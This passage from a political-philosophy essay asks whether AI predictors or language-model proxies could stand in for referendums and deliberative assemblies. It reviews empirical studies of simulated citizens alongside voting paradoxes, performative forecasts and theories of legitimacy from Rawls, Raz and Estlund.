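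Low and colleagues' results suggest that a proxy with little information about a person writes what the language model would write for anybody. They measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means most similar. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that proxies wrote from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 proxies began their opinions with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive. However, the interview average comes from only 33 opinions, and people who sit through an interview may already hold more distinctive views.

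In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a similar arrangement. In a first trial with simulated people, proxies wrote policies for governing groups of AI agents. The proxies agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The team therefore gave them a task with built-in conflict, which was to divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

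In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, the final budget came closer to the wishes of people whose AI proxies were told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact numbers. It also came closer when their proxies spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and ended up further away when they ran on Mistral Large. None of this has to do with how good a person's reasons are. If each resident of a town chose their own proxy, some could gain political power through their choice of software.

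The second experiment involved 746 people, chosen to match the US population on age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each went through three processes: discussing a budget with four AI agents, being interviewed and then sending a proxy to such a discussion, and being interviewed by a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for the proxy and 6.1 for the single system.

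Anthis and colleagues report that proxies recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single system and taking part in person, as measured by a questionnaire after each process. Based on the effect sizes they give for their other two measures of satisfaction, the share was about 58% when people compared all three processes at the end, and 40% when they gave ratings during the discussions. Proxies recovered 82% of the difference on the fairness of the procedure, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

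The participants also changed their own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part in person and 13.9 points after sending a proxy. So people may still reconsider their views when a proxy deliberates for them. But some of the change is probably noise, because people seldom divide a budget the same way twice, and the study had no comparison group that simply stated its preferences twice. Those who took part "in person" talked only to machines, so the results can't show how sending a proxy compares with sitting in a citizens' assembly.

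### Simulated citizens and real opinions

All of these systems start with something a real person said. A cheaper design would build simulated citizens from census data and let them debate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked whether that could work. They required that the simulated citizens hold the opinions of the population they represent and that each one's conclusions depend on what the others say.

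The first condition used 640 fictional Korean profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, answered eight policy questions in the role of each person, choosing between two positions on each question. The questions came from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate, each with about 3,000 real respondents.

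The simulated answers differed from the survey results by about 30 percentage points on average. In the survey, 61% preferred promoting flexible working for parents to raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with all of the simulated citizens. On housing support, the survey split 53 to 47 and the simulation 98 to 2. Profiles helped somewhat. The average gap was 41 points with no profile and 30 points with age, sex, education and region. Adding life stories did not reduce it further.

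The simulation was no better at showing who disagrees with whom. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between groups, such as old and young people, and checked which group favoured a position more. The simulation matched the survey in 49 comparisons, showed the opposite in 51 and showed a tie in 10. The simulated citizens also resembled one another too closely. On the original questionnaires, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, while two simulated people did so 46% to 47% of the time.

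The other five models in the study did no better at matching the direction of group differences. The town's simulated assembly might therefore have the right number of parents, pensioners and residents from each side of the river, but give the pensioners the views of the real parents.

### Changing position without hearing anyone

To test the second condition, Jang and colleagues put six simulated citizens in a group, three on each side of a question, and had each one speak in three rounds. Before the debate and after every round, the model privately answered the survey question again for each citizen. The debates looked convincing. Between 35% and 50% of the simulated citizens changed sides, and as the debates went on, the speakers responded to one another more and gave more reasons.

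The team then ran the same simulated citizens in a *sealed monologue*, in which each saw only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same average split as in the debates. GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers when asked the survey question again with no speeches in between. The others' contributions had a small effect within individual groups, mostly on the one question where the simulated citizens had been divided from the start. Groups tended to end with about the same split whether they began unanimous on either side or evenly divided.

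This undermines the claim to have simulated deliberation, because in deliberation the reasons people hear must be able to affect what they decide. Suppose a father's account of the hour-long bus ride turns a real member of the assembly against closing River School. If she hadn't heard it, she would probably have voted the other way. If her simulated counterpart switches sides whether or not anyone mentions the bus, the father's argument didn't change its vote. The transcript would still show the father speaking and the counterpart agreeing, so reading it can't reveal the problem. Jang and colleagues had two other models grade the contributions, and the sealed monologues scored at least as high as the debates on justification, respect and concern for the common good.

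A simulation that doesn't respond to arguments can match a real assembly's decision only when the arguments have little effect. If the engineer's report on Hill School's roof had persuaded half the members, the simulation could not have reliably reflected their change of mind. This is a problem even for someone who cares only about outcomes, who might otherwise accept any simulation that reaches the decision real people would have reached. Under the standard set by Jarrett and colleagues, a set of monologues that led to the same result would pass. But the monologues would still not be a deliberation, which matters to anyone who thinks a decision gains legitimacy from people having reasoned together.

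### The Shin-Kori poll

Jang and colleagues also had a real case for comparison, South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed a sample of citizens before they received information, after they had studied the arguments, and after a three-day deliberation session.

The team built 498 simulated citizens, giving each the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent to the first survey. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

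| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologues instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |
| Range of all six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% | 28–49% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction. In all six models' simulations, a majority favored halting it after discussion, so a government that relied on any of them would have made the opposite decision. All six models gave the poll's real result correctly when the team asked for it directly, but their simulations did not reproduce it.

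The real discussion changed the panel's total by a tenth of a point, while the simulated discussions changed it by up to 18 points. Many people in the real discussion could still have changed sides, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the total. The organisers did not release the individual answers that would show whether this happened.

In another test, the team gave every simulated citizen the same argument against its position and varied only the supposed source. Fewer citizens changed position when the argument seemed to come from another participant than when it had no source. When it seemed to be their own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% changed position. As in the monologue results, what a model has already written in a role affects its later answers more than what the other speakers contribute.

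The comparison has limits. The real session lasted three days and included experts, moderators and questions, while the simulated one had three short rounds. The models also had only five facts about each person. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and did not fine-tune them, so a more elaborate system might do better. On the reactors, the models did usually identify which of two groups was more in favour of resuming when the real difference exceeded five points, but their estimates for the groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

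### Models built from a person's own words

The best results come from models given a person's own words or votes. Jarrett and colleagues gave their fine-tuned critics the participant's written opinion. Fish and colleagues report that their model accurately predicted, from people's survey answers, how those people would rate statements they hadn't seen. Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75% to 80% for Remesh, a consultation platform that infers users' missing votes from the votes they cast. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues, who had given interviews to inform their proxies, generally agreed that the proxies represented them accurately and said nothing they wouldn't have said. The 640 Korean profiles weren't based on any real person's opinions, so their failure doesn't show that models with that information fail too.

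If the town wanted proxies, it should therefore build them from interviews with residents about the schools rather than from the census. That would partly meet the first of Jang and colleagues' two conditions. The second is harder to meet. When the team told the simulated Shin-Kori panellists which side their real counterparts had taken, the final totals came closer to the real panel's, but mainly because the simulated panellists stayed on that side. A proxy with a fixed opinion would no longer represent a resident well once she would have changed her mind.

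None of these studies followed the same people through a real discussion and a simulated one. Researchers could do this by having 100 residents deliberate in an assembly and their AI proxies deliberate in a simulation of it, then checking whether each proxy changed sides when its resident did. They could then rerun the simulation without the argument that had persuaded a resident and see whether that resident's proxy still switched.

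## Whether there is a single output to predict

A predictor is correct if its output matches the decision the process would have reached, which assumes that the process would have reached one particular decision. But the same residents, with the same opinions, can reach different decisions depending on the order in which they vote, who speaks first, or whether they have read a forecast. When that happens, the council can't use a model to determine which decision to announce, even if the model is right about every resident.

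### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose Hill School has closed, and the town must decide whether to turn the building into a clinic, turn it into a library, or sell it. The 9,000 residents who take part form three equal blocs:

- 3,000 prefer the clinic to the library, and the library to a sale.
- 3,000 prefer the library to a sale, and a sale to the clinic.
- 3,000 prefer a sale to the clinic, and the clinic to the library.

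The clinic beats the library, the library beats a sale, and a sale beats the clinic, each by 6,000 votes to 3,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this Condorcet's paradox. Every resident has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

If the town votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the option introduced last always wins. For example, if the first vote is between the clinic and the library, the clinic wins and then loses to a sale. Even with all 9,000 rankings, no one could predict the result until someone chose the order. A programmer who has the software take the options alphabetically unknowingly decides that the town will sell the building.

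All this assumes that people vote for the option they prefer in each vote. Residents who know one another's rankings might vote differently. If the sale is voted on last, those who most want the clinic can see that if it wins the first vote, it will then lose to the sale, which they like least. So they vote for the library, which wins the first vote and then beats the sale. The table gives the result for each order.

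| Option introduced last | Winner if everyone votes sincerely | Winner if everyone votes strategically |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Sale | Library |
| Clinic | Clinic | Sale |
| Library | Library | Clinic |

With strategic voters, the option introduced last always loses. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the order in which options are introduced and how strategically the residents would have voted.

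Many bodies vote in sequence. *Complexities of Majority Voting* describes parliamentary voting as a series of yes-or-no votes in a specified order, and *No Way Out* (2025) mentions similar procedures in academic committees, boardrooms and international negotiations. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded that it seems possible, in a range of circumstances, to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They were interested partly because their large flying club was about to vote on which aircraft to have in its fleet, and their experiments indicated that the club's eventual choice was not due to chance.

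*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) notes that the effect was clear in experiments that severely restricted conversation among the members, but that nobody had established how much further it extended. Members who can talk may notice how the order affects the result and agree to resist it. A program that only predicts each resident's ranking and then counts the rankings leaves out this possibility.

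### Accidents in deliberation

Discussion adds more ways for the result to vary. Suppose a committee of seven must choose which school to close. Four members lean towards closing Hill and three towards closing River. They state their positions one at a time, and each thinks the others may know something, so once one side leads by two, everyone still to speak joins it. If the first two speakers agree, the whole committee ends up agreeing with them. With a random speaking order, River closes one time in five, even though each member's initial opinion is the same every time.

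Real people are less predictable than this, but chance can always affect the outcome of a deliberation that responds to reasons. River School may close if the father who would have told the assembly about the hour-long bus ride has flu that weekend.

It also matters who is drawn for the assembly. If the town favours closing Hill by 52 to 48, about 31% of randomly chosen assemblies of 100 would start with a majority for closing River, and another 7% would start with a tie.

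Revel and Pénigaud point out that the outcome can also depend on whether the final vote is secret or public, since secrecy protects voters from pressure while a public ballot makes them answer for their choice. They ask which result would be the "real" collective will, and argue that no such will exists independently of some procedure for expressing it.

It is hard to say how often details such as the order of speakers change actual decisions. Overall opinion on the Shin-Kori panel barely moved during its discussions, so a different order might have made no difference there. Nobody can rerun an assembly with the same people once they have heard the arguments, so the nearest substitute would be to hold several assemblies drawn from the same town and see how often they reach different decisions.

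### Forecasts that change the vote

Voters may also react to the forecast itself. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because a published forecast changes what people do (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Polls can have this effect on elections. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, distinguishes the bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the leader, from the underdog effect, in which they move towards whoever is behind. Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Pons and Tricaud examined 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections and found that published rankings of the candidates affected the results.

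In 1954 Herbert Simon replied that a published election forecast can still come true, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* made the same argument about prices. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the result that follows from publishing it, both between 0 and 100%. On a square graph with forecasts along the bottom and results up the side, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The curve R(P) must start on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because no result is lower than 0, and end on or below it at the right edge, because no result is higher than 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere. At that point P = R(P), so the forecast is right even though everyone has read it.

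For example, suppose 52% of voters would choose to close Hill if they saw no forecast. Support falls by 1.5 points for each point that a published forecast is above 50%, because some supporters think they have won and stay at home. A forecast below 50% raises support at the same rate, and the effect never exceeds nine points. If the predictor publishes 52%, support drops to 49% and River closes. The forecast that comes true is 50.8%, the solution to P = 52 − 1.5(P − 50).

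Now suppose that voters follow the leader, which reverses the same effects. A forecast of 61% raises support by nine points, to 61%. A forecast of 43% lowers it by nine points, to 43%. Both forecasts come true, but Hill closes after one and River closes after the other. A forecast of 46% would also come true. The theorem guarantees at least one such forecast, and when there are several, whoever chooses among them can decide which school closes.

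Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to find a forecast that comes true, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

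The curve may also jump, for instance if newspapers print "Hill to close" at 50.1% and "River to close" at 49.9%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event is one point more likely than forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely when the forecast is higher, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number just above it is right on average, and Perdomo proves that a program can find such randomised forecasts efficiently even when the curve jumps. But the program learns by making forecasts and observing what happens after each one, which it can't do for a vote that nobody holds.

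Being right on average may not be worth much either. In Perdomo's example, the randomised forecast leaves the event close to a coin toss, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would make the outcome 99% certain. A forecaster who wants to be accurate therefore has a reason to push the outcome to one extreme. Forecasters are often scored by rules that give honest forecasts the best expected score, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when the forecast does affect the event, any such rule can sometimes favour a forecast that doesn't match the resulting odds over the only one that does.

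A stand-in doesn't escape these problems, even though no vote follows its forecast, because its designers still have to say which vote it forecasts. It could be a vote by people who have seen no forecast, or by people who have been reading polls for weeks, as most voters now do. In the bandwagon example, the first vote closes Hill with 52%, while the second could close either school. If any fifty residents can force a referendum after the announcement, the forecast can again change how people vote.

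### Answering a model strategically

Residents who know that a program is modelling them may adjust what they reveal. Ordinary elections have a similar problem. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that picks a winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and that could elect any of three or more options, either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her ranking. The residents who wanted a clinic but voted for a library misreported their preferences in this way.

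Majority rule between two options gives voters no incentive to misreport their preferences, since someone who wants Hill closed can't do better than vote to close it. A predictor can bring that incentive back. If the program adds up probabilities, the resident whose questionnaire answers gave her a 67% chance of voting to close Hill counts as two thirds of a vote. If she exaggerates how much she minds long bus rides, so that the program triples the weight it gives them, her probability rises to 97% and she gains almost a third of a vote.

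The designers could count each person's more likely choice as one whole vote, which would remove her reason to exaggerate on this question. But the program may use the same answers to predict her votes on roads and housing, where exaggerating could still help her. If the designers instead discount everyone's answers to allow for exaggeration, the honest residents lose influence, which gives them a reason to exaggerate too.

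### When the real votes stop

As long as the town still votes, it can compare the predictions with the results. Suppose the last vote on a recurring question was 5,200 to 4,800, and a net 100 people then switch from the winning side to the losing side each year. After three years the true split is 4,900 to 5,100. A predictor that relies on the old answers still predicts 5,200 to 4,800, and the town has no new result to check it against.

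The town could catch some of the drift by continuing to interview people, but by then they would have lived with the predictor's decisions. If it chose the clinic over the library, residents may come to depend on the clinic and say they want to keep it, though they might have said the same about the library had it been chosen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model "performatively stable" if, on the data that arise while it is in use, no other model would do better. They compare this to an echo chamber, because such data give no reason to change the model, even if a different one would have done better once in use.

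Occasional real votes would restore part of the check, though the predictor may have affected those votes too. Residents who haven't voted for ten years may not vote as they would have if they had never stopped. The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* recounts Alexis de Tocqueville's view that centuries of centralised monarchy had left the French out of practice at governing themselves when the Revolution required them to.

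Assuming that the predictor is accurate solves the problem of drift, but not the problem of the three blocs, because the case of the three blocs has no single result to predict.

### Stable majorities, distributions and fair agendas

A defender of predictors can answer that most decisions are not like the clinic and the library. A choice between two options can't produce a cycle. A choice along a single scale, such as the size of the school budget, can't produce one either if everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. If 70% of the town firmly wants Hill closed, the order of speakers is unlikely to change the result.

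This is a good answer for those cases, but somebody must decide which cases they are. Somebody also reduced the town's problem to two options, when the town could have raised taxes and kept both schools. Even an option with a stable majority can lose under some voting rules, such as Borda count.

A predictor could also report how likely each result is. For the committee of seven, it would give closing Hill an 80% chance and closing River 20%. This shows uncertainty that a single answer leaves out, but the council still has to close one school. If it always picks the more likely result, it departs from the process it claims to follow, because the real committee would choose the other school in about two of ten such decisions. Drawing lots with the same odds would match the committee on average, but the council would then need to justify closing a school by lottery. The odds also depend on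 which speaking orders the designers consider likely. If the chair always speaks first and wants to close River, the chance of closing River doubles to 40%.

The town could try to set the agenda fairly by drawing the order of votes at random. With the three blocs and sincere voters, this gives each option an equal chance, but then the draw determines the decision, and the prediction shows only that all three results were possible. A fixed rule such as alphabetical order is easier to abuse. An official who renames the sale an "auction" moves it from last place to first, and the town gets a library. If the residents vote on the order instead, those who foresee the results will favour the order that ends with their preferred option, so the same problem recurs.

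Real councils need an agenda too, and a chair who sets the order of votes can decide the result. But the chair holds an office that carries this power, members can object to the order before they vote, and their vote then makes one of the possible results the town's decision. Someone who runs a predictor and chooses among three possible results has the same power and needs some authority to use it. The model's accuracy can't provide that authority, because the model is equally accurate whichever result the operator picks. Announcing the choice as "what the town would have decided" also makes it harder to contest. Revel and Pénigaud warn that someone who can claim to represent exactly what the people want can silence opponents in the name of a will those opponents supposedly share.

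## Outcomes: would a perfectly accurate prediction be enough?

Many objections to predictors apply only to inaccurate ones. To see what remains, suppose that the school vote would have exactly one result, that the predictor always gets such results right, and that everyone in town knows this. The argument for skipping the referendum is short:

1. A collective decision process matters only for the decision it yields.
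2. The predictor yields the same decision at a lower cost.
3. So replacing the process with the predictor loses nothing of value.

Premise 2 seems true if the predictor is perfect, and it could save a lot of time. If voting takes each of 10,000 residents half an hour, one referendum takes 5,000 hours. If the predictor were inexpensive to run, the town could also use it for questions that would never go to a referendum, such as the bus timetable, which officials now decide. The predictor would then replace an official's judgement, and residents' views might count for more than they do today.

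But a referendum does more than decide which school closes. Lazar and Manuali point out that political contests bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and that people come up with new policies because they take part in public life. During a real campaign, a retired builder might show that the engineer had overestimated the cost of Hill's roof. A perfect predictor has to account for his effect on the vote, but if it announces only the totals, the town never learns what he knew and may overpay for the next roof. The predictor could publish such findings too, but it would then be doing much more than predicting a vote.

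### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

Premise 1 is more plausible for some processes than for others. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. They differ in whether there is a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure, and in whether the procedure is sure to meet it.

In *perfect* procedural justice, there is a standard for the right outcome that is separate from the procedure, and the procedure always meets it. If a fair division of a cake is an equal one, the group can have one person cut it and take the last piece. The cutter will make the pieces equal to get as much as possible. In *imperfect* procedural justice, there is a separate standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant only if she committed the crime, yet a properly run trial can still convict an innocent person.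 In *pure* procedural justice, there is no separate standard. After a series of fair bets, any distribution of the money is fair, as long as the players joined voluntarily and nobody cheated. Rawls said that a pure procedure "must actually be carried out", because nothing else makes one distribution fair and another unfair.

These distinctions raise problems for the replacement argument. Premise 1 is plausible where a separate standard exists, but then the town should try to meet that standard, and matching the procedure's result is only a means of doing so. If a machine could determine whether a defendant was guilty, the court would not need another machine to predict the jury's verdict. Without a separate standard, the town can aim only at the procedure's result, but on Rawls's account someone has to carry out the procedure. The argument is strongest where a right answer exists and a vote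 is the best available evidence of it, because a perfect forecast of the vote is then equally good evidence.

Rawls thought that politics was at best imperfect procedural justice, since no constitution can guarantee just laws. But he also thought that the principles of justice often permit several policies. In such cases, which he called "quasi-pure", a law is just if it is one of the permitted policies and the legislature has in fact enacted it under a just constitution. If a town could justly close either of two schools, this account seems to require the town to make an actual choice between them.

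However, his argument that a pure procedure must actually be carried out does not clearly rule out a perfect predictor. He denied that a distribution is fair just because fair bets could have led to it, since almost any distribution could have come about that way. A perfect predictor gives only the one result that would have happened.

### A coin toss with a known result

Suppose two families have equal claims to the last place at a school, and the head teacher plans to toss a coin for it. A machine that can measure everything relevant to the toss has already correctly predicted that the coin will land heads. May she give the place to the family assigned heads without tossing the coin?

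Whether the result is fair depends on when she assigned the sides. If the Okafors already had heads when she consulted the machine, nobody could have used its answer to favour them, and consulting it was as good a way of drawing lots as tossing the coin. If she consulted the machine first and then gave the Okafors heads, she chose the winner, and tossing the coin afterwards would not make the result fair. So the toss is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. She also has to fix in advance which toss the machine will predict, or she could keep asking about different tosses until she liked the answer.

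The Lunds might complain that they lost their chance of winning. But if the machine can work out the result of the toss beforehand, they only ever had a chance in the sense that nobody knew the result, and they still had that chance until the machine answered. If the toss is truly random, the machine can't predict it. The Lunds could more reasonably complain that they can watch a coin land but can't see inside a machine, though this matters less once both families know that the machine is never wrong.

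So the head teacher may hand over the place without a toss. This does not refute Rawls, because she still held a lottery by assigning the sides and then using the machine to draw the winner.

Rawls's own example of betting is harder to replace with a prediction. Suppose a machine knows that if Ben had offered Ann an even bet of 100 dollars on a coin toss yesterday, she would have accepted and lost. The machine can stand in for the coin, but Ben still can't collect the 100 dollars, because Ann owes him nothing unless she actually accepted the bet.

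Defenders of prediction have to treat votes like the coin, as information that a machine can supply just as well. If votes are more like Ann's acceptance, they change what the town may do to its residents, and only the residents can cast them. But a referendum also binds people who voted against the result or didn't vote, and they accepted nothing, so the comparison with betting is imperfect. Opponents of prediction therefore need another account of what voting does, such as one based on equal standing or control.

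### The best decision or the predicted one

Instrumentalists accept premise 1. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, calls any political regime a tool and holds that a society should have whichever one would produce the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. He gives the example of five strangers in danger high on a mountain who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers, but the two who aren't demand an equal say in choosing the route. Arneson sides with the mountaineers because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if their participation makes it worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

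He would say the same if a wrong turn meant only broken bones or an extra night in the cold. He also doesn't rely on the idea that the experts may control the novices for their own good, since the novices could be free to climb down alone if that endangered nobody else. His illustration is unusually favourable to his view, because everyone on the rope wants to get down alive and the mountaineers' records show that they know how. But in the town, some families care most about short bus rides and others about low taxes, so residents may disagree about which result is best even when they agree on all the facts.

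The coin case isn't a problem for Arneson's view either. He points out that someone can think it fair to give two people equal chances at something they can't share, if there is no reason to favour one of them, and still deny that democracy is a fair procedure in this sense. The two families had equal claims to the place, but it may be better to close one of the schools than the other.

Instrumentalism therefore supports replacing the referendum, but not necessarily with a predictor. Suppose the town will face 20 such decisions, and referendums would choose the better option in 14 of them. A perfect predictor would repeat all six mistakes. If a justifier would get 17 right, an instrumentalist should prefer the justifier. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun considers the related possibility that AI systems might deserve their own votes in some contexts, for example because they might process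 more information than human voters, avoid certain biases or represent future generations.

The mistakes a predictor would repeat can be grave. Arneson asks readers to picture Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, with every Catholic free to vote and a stable Protestant majority passing laws that subordinate Catholics to Protestants. Laws based on perfect predictions of those votes would have subordinated Catholics just as thoroughly. Arneson and Wall would trade some political equality for greater equality overall, so both could favour a stand-in that overruled such a majority, if it really made people more equal overall.

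An instrumentalist might still choose the predictor because the town can check its forecasts against a real vote, but has no such check for a justifier. Someone who controlled the justifier could present their own preferences as the best outcome, and residents would struggle to prove them wrong. Arneson's earlier *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* also judges a form of government by its consequences over time, compared with those of any feasible alternative. By that standard, the town would have to consider the effects of relying on a predictor for decades, and one good forecast about a school would be weak evidence of those effects.

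### Authority as a service

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. Under his *service conception*, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The main condition, the *normal justification thesis*, is that a person conforms better to the reasons that already apply to her if she intends to be guided by the authority than if she does not (*The Service Conception*). For example, a truck driver already has reason not to drive onto a bridge that would collapse under her truck. The engineers who set the weight limit know better than she does what the bridge can bear, so she does better by obeying the limit than by guessing.

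Residents of the town already have reason to give its children a good education at a cost the town can afford. Suppose they act on those reasons better by following the result of a referendum than by each following their own judgement. They would do just as well by following a perfect predictor, because its result would be to close the same school. Under the normal justification thesis, the predictor is therefore as legitimate as the referendum, unless holding the vote creates new reasons. It might if, for example, people have reason to respect what their neighbours have actually chosen.

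Raz added a second condition: on the matter in question, it must be more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. The weight limit probably meets this condition, but the choice of whom to marry probably doesn't. A critic of predictors can argue that a town's choice of schools is more like choosing whom to marry, and that residents should make it themselves even if they sometimes choose badly. If so, a justifier would also fail the condition, even if it had a better record than the voters.

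Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz did not require people to understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its performance. When the authority is a predictor, people can easily assess the wrong thing. Fifty correct forecasts out of fifty show that it can predict how the town would vote, but they show that residents do well to follow it only if the town votes well.

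Other critics think the service conception leaves out something that political authority needs. Raz discusses the complaint that it overlooks a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is the wrong test for a democratic authority. For example, suppose the council of a neighbouring town would make better decisions about Hill and River than the residents would. The council might pass that test, but few people would think it could therefore close Hill School. It seems to lack the right relationship to the residents, and more accurate decisions would not give it one.

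### Estlund's epistemic proceduralism

Estlund's two requirements, that a procedure beat a coin toss and be justifiable to all reasonable citizens, belong to a view he calls *epistemic proceduralism*. On this view, a decision can be legitimate because of how well the procedure behind it tends to find good answers, even when the decision itself is wrong. He compares this to a jury trial, where a jailer may hold someone convicted in a properly run trial even if the jury made a mistake, but a vigilante may not lock up even a guilty person.

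Estlund rejects two simpler positions. The first is that only fairness matters, in which case the town could choose which school to close by tossing a coin, since that would treat every resident equally. Most people would think this foolish, so they must expect voting to do better than chance. The second is that knowing the right answer gives someone the right to impose it. Rost reports that Estlund calls this the "expert/boss fallacy".

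A perfect predictor passes the first part of Estlund's test whenever the referendum does, because it gives the right answer as often. But if the referendum never took place, it can't be what makes the closure of Hill legitimate. Using a predictor is a different procedure and needs its own justification. Reasonable citizens might accept being bound by a count of their votes and still object to giving the same power to a machine and its operators. Accuracy alone doesn't answer that objection, so Estlund's view allows that a predictor could be legitimate but doesn't support the claim that matching the vote is enough to make it so.

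His comparison with trials can also test premise 1. Suppose a machine can perfectly predict the verdict a jury would return, and a judge sends a defendant to prison based on its prediction, without a trial. Innocent people are no more likely to go to prison than they would be with a jury. Even so, many people would probably think the judge had wronged the defendant, who never heard the evidence or had a chance to answer it.

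An instrumentalist can reply that this reaction comes from experience of real governments, which would abuse a power to imprison people without trial. That explains well why people distrust the judge, but it doesn't show that the defendant has no complaint when the machine is perfect. The comparison supports only a limited conclusion about the schools, because losing a hearing that decides one's own freedom is much worse than losing one vote among 10,000.

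### One hundred and one proxies

There is another way in which replacing voters might lose something, even for people who care only about results. The *Condorcet jury theorem*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, concerns a choice between two options, one of which is right. If each of n voters (an odd number) has the same chance p > ½ of choosing it, and their votes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

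P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. As n grows, P approaches 100%. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

Lazar and Manuali ask what would happen to this result if language models voted in place of citizens. That depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently. If all 101 proxies run on the same model and it makes the same mistake for every resident, they will all be right or all be wrong, so the majority will be right only 55% of the time, the same as a single voter.

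This matters even if the proxies aren't identical. Suppose each proxy has some chance of copying a shared judgement, and otherwise votes independently. The shared judgement and the independent votes are each right 55% of the time, so each proxy is too. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Chance that each proxy copies the shared judgement | 101 proxies | 10,001 proxies |
|---|---|---|
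| 0% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 74% | 62% |
| 20% | 60% | 55% |
| 100% | 55% | 55% |

In this model, a large enough group can outvote a mistaken shared judgement when the chance of copying is below about 9%. Above that, the majority usually follows the mistake, and does so more often as the group grows, so 10,001 proxies do worse than 101 when each has a 10% chance of copying. Testing the proxies one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each is right 55% of the time in every row.

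Nobody knows where real proxies would fall in this table. In the study by Jang and colleagues, the simulated Koreans resembled one another too closely, which suggests a strong shared influence. But they were not modelled on actual individuals, and the survey questions had no agreed right answers.

Human voters aren't independent either. Thousands of residents may read the same misleading article about Hill's roof. Rawls noted that discussion also makes votes depend on one another, so that simple calculations of this kind don't apply. He still expected discussion to improve decisions, because it pools what people know and widens the range of arguments. If one resident tells the others about the retired builder's estimate, their votes become more alike and probably better. A fair test would therefore compare the proxies' shared errors with those of real voters who had talked to one another.

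The objection doesn't apply to perfectly accurate proxies. If every proxy votes exactly as its resident would, the 101 proxies cast the same votes as the 101 residents, and their majority is also right 84% of the time. A perfect predictor of the result does equally well. The objection applies only to proxies that replace some of their residents' errors with the model's own. It also doesn't apply if residents are only expressing preferences, because the jury theorem is about questions with a right answer. If the shared model is right more than 84% of the time, proxies that copy it will be right more often than a majority of independent voters, though the town could then just ask the model directly.

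Even perfectly accurate proxies could make worse decisions over time if residents paid less attention to public questions because they no longer had to vote on them. If each resident's chance of being right fell from 55% to 49%, the majority of 101 independent votes would be right only about 42% of the time, and so would proxies that predicted those votes perfectly.

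## Equal standing, control and participation

A decision can match people's views without being under their control. Suppose a mayor is good at guessing what the town wants and always does it. If opinion changed, her decisions would change too. But if she stopped following opinion, residents would have no way to overrule her. After a binding referendum, the law requires her to carry out the result, so residents don't have to rely on her goodwill.

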